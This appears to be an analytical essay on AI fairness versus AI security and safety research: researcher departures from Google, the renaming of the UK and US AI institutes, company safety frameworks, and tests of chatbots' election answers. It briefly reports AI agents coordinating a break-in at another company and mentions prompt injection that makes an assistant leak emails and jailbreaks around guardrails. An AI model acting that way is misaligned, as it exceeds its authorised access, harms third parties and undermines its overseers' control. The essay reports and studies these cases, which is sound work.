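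Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, and their departures also began with a dispute over publication. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

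Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, but did not say that Google had fired Gebru.

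Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had been using a program to search her messages for examples of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's treatment. When the paper appeared at FAccT that March, VentureBeat's *Researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models* described both women as former leaders of the team.

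The three cases are more alike than the difference between the fields would suggest. Carlini and Gebru both objected to how Google decided what its researchers could publish. But Carlini chose to leave and had an offer from a rival developer among others, while Gebru lost her job during the dispute and founded a research institute a year later. Carlini's papers usually showed a weakness that a developer might try to fix, whereas Gebru questioned in hers whether companies should keep building ever larger models, as Google planned to do. That may explain why the two disputes ended differently, but so may the people involved, the four years between them, or Gebru's complaints about how Google treated women and minorities. Mitchell joined another AI company, Hugging Face, within the year, so a public dispute with Google did not keep her from working in the industry.

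### Teams that closed and organisations that opened

In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half of its 7,500 employees, including almost everyone on Rumman Chowdhury's machine-learning ethics team, which had helped run the first public bias bounty. Musk said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Layoffs on that scale could explain cuts to any team, but this one lost a much larger share of its staff than the company as a whole.

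Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, according to a March 2023 report in the newsletter Platformer. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off a few months later while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, in which an executive described strong pressure from top management to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had been adding people to its product teams to do such work.

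Both accounts can be true. Moving ethics staff into product teams may give them more influence over a particular product, but it also makes them answerable to managers who want to ship it. Some of the work continued under another name. Microsoft's AI red team, for instance, tested an image generator for gender stereotypes. Counting only teams with "ethics" in their titles would miss that work. Even so, 30 people no longer had a team whose main job was to ask such questions.

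Several of the people who left founded their own organisations. In December 2021, a year to the day after announcing her departure from Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. She wanted it to be independent of large technology companies. Chowdhury later co-founded Humane Intelligence, which built the 2023 contest at DEF CON and needed the companies to supply their models for it. Outside organisations can choose their own questions and publish without an employer's approval, but they usually have less access to a model than its developer does, and they depend on donors or clients.

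### What employers advertise for

The largest set of figures comes from Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. Zurek analysed three years of AI safety and security postings, up to March 2026, from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it calls for. These are the three most common in each setting:

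| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Research 54.4%, policy 39.1%, software engineering 33.0% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

Information security accounts for half the jobs at AI developers, but the category includes people who protect a company's computers from intruders and may never study a language model. Only 52 of the developers' 314 information-security postings, about one in six, also carried the research tag, compared with 32 of 45 at universities. The tags cover only the main skills, so some of the other developer jobs may involve research too. Still, most of the demand seems to be for engineers and network defenders, who share a professional culture with jailbreak researchers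 but do a different job.

The board, which is central to the alignment community, has a tag for computer security but none for fairness or ethics. A posting for someone to measure discrimination would appear under "research", "policy" or "data", if it appeared at all, since the board's staff select jobs that they think will have a high impact. Zurek's figures therefore can't be used to count the fairness researchers that the developers wanted.

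Individual job advertisements show the same overlap between safety and security. In 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed OpenAI's "Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats" job under both "AI safety & policy" and "Information security". OpenAI's London posting for a *Data Scientist, Safety* describes teams that deal with misuse, misalignment, fraud and abuse, and that protect vulnerable users. A fairness researcher could do part of that work, because checking whether a safeguard protects vulnerable users requires comparing them with other users.

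Other employers may be hiring where developers are not. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed and found that organisations often add responsibility for AI to an existing privacy role. One person then handles accountability, risk management and legal compliance, and coordinates the lawyers and engineers. That person may well be the first to hear that a hiring tool rejects too many women, even if they have never published fairness research at a venue such as FAccT.

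All these figures describe vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) notes that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

### Why security researchers might find more jobs

It seems likely that developers hire more people from security than from fairness research, but nobody has measured this. If so, the simplest explanation is that security helps them sell their products. A bank will not buy an AI agent that leaks account details whenever an email contains the right hidden text. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier, while research accounted for 12% and 7%. Companies trying this hard to sell have a reason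 to hire people who can keep a product from being hijacked.

Developers also have a reason to worry about discrimination, since a bank that uses their models can get into legal trouble over biased lending. But the law often holds the bank responsible, so the bank may hire the specialist instead. The privacy postings are consistent with this. If banks and other customers commonly do this hiring, fairness work has moved to people who can see how a system treats applicants but can't retrain the model.

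Another possibility is that employers avoid researchers whose findings embarrass them. The disputes over Gebru and Mitchell fit this explanation best, while Twitter's layoffs fit it poorly because they hit so many other teams. Security researchers embarrass companies as well, and Carlini's account suggests that they too suffer for it. The safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were not fairness researchers either. If they were punished for talking to outsiders, as they suspect, the risk extends to anyone whose work involves criticism. Companies may find some kinds of criticism easier to turn into good news than others. A company can announce that it has blocked a jailbreak, but it has no comparable announcement to make when researchers conclude that its product should be smaller or should not exist.

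Political pressure does not easily explain the early closures. President Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing came in July 2025, more than two years after the last of these teams closed. The order may have made companies warier of fairness work, but job data that does not tag fairness roles cannot show whether it did. Twitter is the hardest case to explain, because Musk had objected to the company's content policies before he bought it and was also losing money.

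Finally, some researchers would rather not work for a developer. People who think it is sometimes right to build nothing have an obvious reason to avoid a company that builds AI. Gebru chose to make DAIR independent, though only after losing her job at a developer. Carlini preferred to work for a developer and gave practical reasons. Job advertisements are no evidence of either preference, because they don't show who decided not to apply.

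Developers could narrow down the cause by publishing how many people from each background applied, received offers, accepted and later left. If few fairness researchers applied, their own preferences would be a likely cause, although some might have stayed away because of what happened to Gebru. If many applied and few got offers, the cause would lie with the employers. Even then, the numbers would not show whether a company saw no commercial use for fairness research or feared what the researchers would publish.

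## What "AI safety" should cover, and what institutions made it cover

Researchers who count safety papers or safety jobs get different totals depending on how they define "safety". The definition also affects who receives grants, whom governments consult and which risks a company promises to control.

### Three meanings of the term

In its broadest use, "AI safety" covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development or use of AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Safety Conception.

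Others use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents, not attacks. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They put bias under safety, so a medical system could be secure against data theft and still unsafe because it is biased.

A third group uses "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, especially from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but work as if this narrower one were true. They cite as evidence mission statements, the alignment community's main web forum and a well-known paper that defines the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

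The three meanings sort the same cases differently:

| Case | Any harm | Accidents only | Catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's model turns down too many good applicants from one group | Safety | Safety | Not safety |
| Hidden text in a web page makes an assistant leak its owner's emails | Safety | Security | Not safety |
| A terrorist gets past a model's guardrails for help with a biological weapon | Safety | Security | Safety |
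| A very capable system escapes its developer's control | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Someone who means accidents includes the lender and leaves out the terrorist, while someone who means catastrophe does the reverse.

The line between accident and attack is also hard to draw. A fraudster may use a freely available model that has no guardrails, so the user means harm but nobody has attacked the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the same event was an accident for OpenAI and an attack on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often falls where safety and security overlap. They still want separate terms, because the two problems need different tools and funders and regulators should know which one they are addressing.

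### The argument for the broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not try to settle how people use the term. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument has seven steps:

1. A good concept should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and using it should help to reduce harm.
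2. Preventing harm is what this research has in common. It connects philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power with technical work on detecting unusual inputs.
3. A narrower concept loses such connections. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A model produces hate speech for the same reason that it produces instructions for bombs, which is that its training data contained both.
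4. A wider concept would let in research that does not aim to prevent harm, and nothing would then unite the field.
5. A research community will be good at reducing harm if it ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and if governments choose advisers by what they know about preventing it.
6. A narrower concept puts some projects and advisers at a disadvantage before anyone has compared their merits.
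7. The broad concept therefore serves both purposes best.

An example supports the sixth step. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only one might write that the results will help to control future systems. Under the catastrophic meaning, only that team has done safety research. People who already accept that meaning are the most likely to write such a sentence, so the definition works as gatekeeping.

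If the argument is sound, research on bias and research on catastrophe should appear at the same conferences, and AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose money and attention. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, because a community organised around preventing harm would still fund it if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it does not have more merit than other work, but they give no estimate, and a reader who suspects the opposite can still accept the seven steps.

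The fifth step is weaker than it looks because it describes a community that ranks projects correctly, which would do well whatever it called itself. Real funders have to guess, because although they can measure whether a product's error rates have become more equal, nobody can measure how much a project has lowered the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Under a broad label, money might go to whatever produces results within a year, and a narrow label is one way to protect research that can't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about how actual funders and institutes behave, which they would need to rule this out.

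The argument is also about a field of research. Someone could accept all seven steps and still think that a particular institute or company team should concentrate on a few risks, just as a cancer hospital does not have to treat every disease that medicine covers.

The broad meaning of "AI safety" leaves out part of what fairness researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom a system has already hurt. The broad meaning may also exclude explaining decisions to applicants so that they can challenge them. On these terms, *Gender Shades* would count as AI safety research, but work on who gave a company the right to judge applicants by software might not.

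### The argument for a narrow meaning

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) collects arguments against a broad definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment community, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it for fair loans are different projects, and that people think better about different problems when they have different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to name their exact concern, such as deepfakes.

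Albergotti bases his own argument on expertise and clear remits. He asks readers to imagine the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No agency could do all of this well, and he thinks the people who try to keep AI from helping terrorists should not also decide how diverse the people in generated pictures should be.

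The comparison is a good one, but he does not mention that it depends on another American agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, handling discrimination at work. A narrow remit is a sensible way to divide responsibility when another body has the job of dealing with the remaining harms and the staff and powers to do it, but otherwise it leaves nobody responsible for them.

There is also a political argument for a narrow definition. In early 2024 conservatives were mocking Google's Gemini for producing pictures of America's founding fathers as black. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee that March told Albergotti that a broad definition could make "AI safety" sound like "woke AI". Both parties support work to counter biological weapons, but that work might then suffer because of an unrelated dispute.

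Yudkowsky went further and guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. He gave no evidence for this, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument shows that people can want the broad term for other reasons.

### Safety as a branch of engineering

For engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants, safety means listing the ways a system could cause harm in its setting (hazard identification), estimating how likely each is (risk analysis) and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. Heidy Khlaaf, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, whose work Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, have all urged AI researchers to learn from this tradition. Raji and Dobbe took a safety engineer's approach when they tested the scheme in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" against real cases, because a hazard depends on where and how people use a system. For example, a chatbot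 that is safe enough for drafting party invitations may be dangerous in a pharmacy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining AI safety as only work that uses engineering methods, because that would exclude philosophical research on power-seeking and a proposal to license models by the amount of computing used to train them. They also doubt that traditional safety engineering has any equivalent of an AI agent that pursues its own goals.

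Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against a view that few people may hold. They admit that some writers claim only that AI developers should apply lessons from safety engineering. Their main example of the stronger view is a 2023 paper by Weidinger and others, who recommended the approach precisely because it could cover the concerns of both the ethics and safety communities. The milder view is compatible with the broad definition but adds a demand for evidence. For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a project can count as AI safety because of its aim alone, while a safety engineer would also want evidence that it deals with a real hazard.

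### Who decides what counts as harm

Under all of these definitions, someone still has to decide which harms count. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised this issue in a 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?" Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they argue that people with unchecked technology have used it for power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting both.

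*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that differ widely on what AI safety should cover. The Blueprint treats discrimination as a safety problem that can arise when a system is working normally. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

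Wang calls safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea that different communities can share without agreeing on a definition. This helps them work together, since a civil-rights lawyer and a biosecurity expert can both support a law on "safe AI". It also hides the choices they have made. In Wang's view, people who speak of a risk to all humanity rarely have to say whom they are protecting, because the answer is everyone. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, challenged that habit at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She asked whether a woman faces an existential threat when her abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures.

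Nelson told Albergotti that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the narrowing was new. Albergotti wrote that a small group worried about catastrophe had used the phrase for most of a decade, while people who studied bias considered theirs a separate field. Albergotti is closer to the record on how the phrase was used, since Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a problem neighbouring AI safety in 2016. Nelson has a better case about the work itself, because researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams were trying to make algorithms less harmful under other names. Neither the history of the phrase nor the history of the work settles what the term should mean now.

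### Britain: from "Safety" to "Security"

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad definition of safety. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to both Houses the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

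Both documents exclude bias from the institute's work, but they leave different impressions of whether it had ever been included. Sunak's promise is evidence that it had, although Nelson complained to Albergotti in March 2024, eleven months before the renaming, that the British institute had confined itself to technical problems with future advanced systems. Bias was probably part of the official remit but never a high priority in practice. If so, Kyle described the staff's habits fairly and did not mention the previous government's promise.

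Kyle's examples of security threats were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all harms that people might do to others with AI's help. This differs from the computer-security sense of "security", which Lin and colleagues use to mean protecting an AI system from attackers. Kyle announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. He also kept a central concern of the alignment community, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

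Kyle said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Their complaint points to a weakness in Albergotti's comparison with workplace safety, because a challenge fund can support useful research but, unlike the government's institute, does not test new models before their release.

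Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the change from a safety engineering perspective. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might examine the risks of using advanced models in defence, but warned that officials might give such systems a superficial check in the name of security and declare them ready. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships, whereas Kyle had described partnerships with the leading companies as part of how the institute works.

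The *International AI Safety Report*, for which the institute provides the secretariat, also narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) focused on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, reasoning that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. They left the other risks to efforts such as a new United Nations panel. The independent writers had full control of the content, so the overlap with the institute's new remit does not show that the government asked for the change.

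### The United States: three names in three years

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "safety" about as broadly as anyone has. Wang finds in it concerns ranging from civil rights and disruption at work to biological threats and foreigners' training of models. The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up within the standards agency NIST, had a similarly broad mandate, and Albergotti lists nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills among its subjects. The broad meaning was therefore official policy when the advisory committee held its discussion in March 2024. The person who attended thought the meeting had strengthened the push to include more than physical threats.

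The institute was moving towards national security before Biden left office. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland-security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The taskforce continued after the change of government and was still growing in May 2026.

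In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre still tests models, so Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was partly right to welcome it as the same core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). But it covers fewer subjects and has gained a commercial purpose. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Discrimination is not among its listed duties, which also include looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and trying to protect American companies from what it considers unnecessary regulation abroad.

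The longer name follows a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. An agency that uses the word for all AI can no longer use it to single out the systems that worry the alignment community most.

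By late 2026 the centre's condition was a bigger problem than its name. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Jay Obernolte,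 the Republican congressman behind a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Some information is public. NIST is asking for public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Its news page has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But a guide to methods does not show the public how American companies' newest models performed, which is what Congress had asked about.

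The US government has given security more weight. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that focuses on cybersecurity and tells agencies to expand their oversight. It asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

### What companies' safety frameworks include

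Companies define what safety covers, at least for their most powerful models, in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 developers as they stood in early 2026. Most address the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or speed up AI research. Google's also covers harmful manipulation.

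Besides NVIDIA's framework, only Cohere's mentions discrimination. Its category for harm in ordinary, non-malicious use covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Cohere rates each risk by its likelihood and severity in the setting where a customer uses the model. This approach is much closer to fairness research than testing the model's capabilities would be.

The developers' trade body explains the omissions in Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A risk belongs in a framework, on its account, if it has four features:

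- The model adds to the danger that existing tools, such as search engines, already pose.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm.
- The harm could happen suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

Discrimination meets some of these conditions easily. The path to harm is better documented than for autonomous AI, a risk that the Forum calls entirely novel. A single model used by thousands of employers could affect a great many people. Whether the model adds to the danger depends on how biased the human recruiters were. The last condition is the hardest to meet because unfair rejections usually build up slowly and a company can change its software, although a person cannot get back years spent out of work.

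The frameworks' design is another obstacle, because their safeguards depend on a model gaining a dangerous ability. For example, a model may suddenly become able to help a novice make a nerve agent. Treating one group worse than another is instead a pattern in how a system performs, and it can be present in weak and strong models alike.

The Forum notes that many developers have other policies for other risks, so a company whose safety framework omits discrimination does not necessarily ignore it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislators are starting to build these frameworks into their reporting requirements. A company may then never have to report on a risk that it leaves out.

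That study also scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Naming discrimination therefore doesn't show that a framework is thorough, and even the companies that cover only catastrophic risks fall far short of safety engineering standards.

### Research traditions or national politics?

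Security researchers do not seem to have asked anyone to drop bias from AI safety. Qi and colleagues wanted developers to attend to both safety and security, and Lin and colleagues classify bias as a safety problem. The security tradition supplied methods. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers adapted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 11 of 12 companies' policies include measures to protect model weights from theft. These methods make it easier to plan for a terrorist than for a careless lender, so they may have skewed the choice of risks toward deliberate attacks without anyone intending it.

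Politics explains the new names better. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump reversed Biden's AI policies in January 2025 and signed an order against "woke AI" in government that July. Between those dates, the American institute was renamed without the word "safety". Kyle announced the British change less than four weeks after Trump took office, in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. His pairing of bias with freedom of speech also comes from political arguments about online content, since neither research tradition defines its subject that way. This evidence is circumstantial. Kyle's stated reason was that the public expected such an institute to work on serious security risks, and neither his letter nor his statement mentions the US government.

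The first company frameworks left out discrimination in 2023, when the White House was asking companies to deal with it, so the politics of 2025 cannot explain the omission. The alignment community is a more likely influence. METR, which studies the loss of control over AI, published an early guide to such frameworks in the same period, and several of Anthropic's founders came from alignment research. The companies also had their own interest in leaving discrimination out. Every current model shows some bias, so a strict limit on discrimination could have applied to products already on sale, while the limits on catastrophic abilities applied mostly to models that did not yet exist.

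Fairness researchers had their greatest influence on the official documents of 2023, and much of that influence disappeared when governments changed. It has lasted longer in a few places that do not depend on elections. In February 2026, seven months after the order against "woke AI", Bengio and colleagues found that NVIDIA's framework still listed discrimination as a risk.

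## What each tradition tends to miss

A blind spot is a kind of failure that a tradition's own methods would not reveal even if people applied them well. This makes it harder to correct than a deliberate omission. A developer that chooses to leave discrimination out of its safety framework, for example, could reverse that choice at any time.

A tradition can miss a failure because it lies outside the tradition's scope or because the usual tests can't detect it. If skilled researchers would find the failure with their usual tests and plenty of time, it was missed because of scope. Safety papers rarely mention race, but many could report benchmark results by group, so that omission is mostly one of scope. Attack tests on a filter, however, count the forbidden messages that get through, so they can't show that the filter also blocks harmless messages in African American English.

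### Failures without an attacker

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another, from an outside supplier, classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot offers crisis support, and a briefly stressed employee becomes the subject of a formal report.

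A security tester would draw up a threat model and look for someone who wants to read the messages or tamper with the classifier, but there is no such person here. Testing only the language model for bias would probably find nothing either, since the harm comes from how the components combine. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine those combinations, although each supplier usually sees only its own part.

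Security methods also have trouble with harm spread across many small errors. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) describes how "hundreds of small mistakes" in chatbots' answers could frustrate voters until they give up. If a million people each asked a chatbot how to vote, and 6% of the answers could make someone miss a deadline, 60,000 votes would be at risk, but no single answer would look like an incident.

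Security tests also don't show whether anyone should run a system at all. Software meant to recognise criminals by their faces could keep out every intruder and work exactly as designed, but it would still be worthless because a face doesn't reveal whether someone is a criminal.

Security researchers can reply that planning for attackers also covers many accidents. In their worst-case formula, the attacker can normally choose to change nothing, in which case the loss under attack is never lower than the ordinary average loss. A developer who reduced the loss under attack to zero would therefore remove the ordinary errors too. In practice nobody reduces it to zero, and the formula covers only the harms that someone has included in the loss. Security engineers can reasonably leave it to a system's owners or to legislators to decide whether the system should exist, provided that somebody does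 ask.

### Failures that an audit would not find

A fairness audit such as *Gender Shades* measures how a system performs on a fixed set of cases. Its photographs show members of parliament who weren't trying to fool the system. An attacker can read a published audit, see what the developer has fixed and try something else, so a good result may not last even if the model stays the same.

Audits can also miss dangers that grow with capability. Error rates often fall as models improve, so auditors may record a more capable model as progress even if it has also become better at breaking into computers. Auditors need an existing system to examine, so it is hard for them to detect a danger before it appears.

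Fairness researchers can repeat their audits and measure the success of attacks separately for each group. Singapore's red teamers did something similar when they compared attacks in English and Khmer. Some fairness researchers had a more ambitious answer to the dangers of growing capability. They argued that many deployed systems were not capable enough to do even their intended jobs.

### The claim that deployed AI often does not work

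Raji, Kumar and colleagues objected in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that critics of AI, like the companies selling it, tend to assume that a product works and then argue about its other effects. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and it should not be on the market.

They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four types:

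- **Impossible tasks.** Some software tries to infer criminality from a face. Other software tries to predict crime, although complete and accurate records of where crimes occur do not exist.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors.
- **Failures after deployment.** Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial-recognition searches.
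- **Communication failures.** A start-up called ScaleFactor sold accounting software as AI, while human accountants did most of the work by hand.

Raji and colleagues also found an omission in their own tradition. They observed that audits of hiring software mostly check whether selection rates meet the 80% guideline and rarely mention whether the software can identify good employees. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass such an audit, because it would select about the same share of every large group.

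The cases come from a database of failures, so they show how systems fail but not how often. The argument still reached people outside the fairness tradition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the list of failure types in its chapter on malfunctions.

Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature", reasoning that a system has to work before it can work too well. Whether or not that judgement was right in 2022, it is wrong in 2026, after OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at another company. But the broader premise is still useful for judging particular products. A model that can find weaknesses in software may still give a voter the wrong deadline, and no improvement in models will make faces reveal criminality. Buyers still need evidence that a product can do what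 they want it to do, but they can't assume that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. Its founder reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete, so most of the test resembled ordinary use.

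The companies' responses appear in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR story. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That describes a separate test, in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, better than it describes the questions about voting rules.

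A security researcher would start with someone who wants to mislead voters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a June test of six models in English and Spanish. For each of ten states, the test included 15 ordinary questions and five that such a person might ask, each built around a false or misleading claim on a subject such as voting by noncitizens.

In English, no model endorsed the misleading claims more than 4% of the time. But 29% of the English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, while the models rejected misleading claims about as often as in English.

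A tester who used only the misleading questions would therefore have missed most of the errors and the difference between languages. Those questions were mild attacks, since each was a single leading question and a real attacker would keep trying. More persistent attacks would have tested the models' resistance better, but would have revealed no more about what happens to a voter who asks a plain question. De la Fuente and colleagues chose several states for their recently changed or disputed rules, so the error rates may be higher than they would be nationwide.

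Fairness methods easily reveal the language gap. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The technology-policy organisation CDT (2024) had earlier tested five chatbots with 77 questions relevant to voters with disabilities, and more than a third of the answers contained incorrect information. But an audit that only compared groups would pass a chatbot that misled everyone equally. It could also miss deliberate manipulation. McQue reported that campaigns and influence operations are writing material for chatbots to repeat, so a chatbot that passes an audit in June could give worse answers by October.

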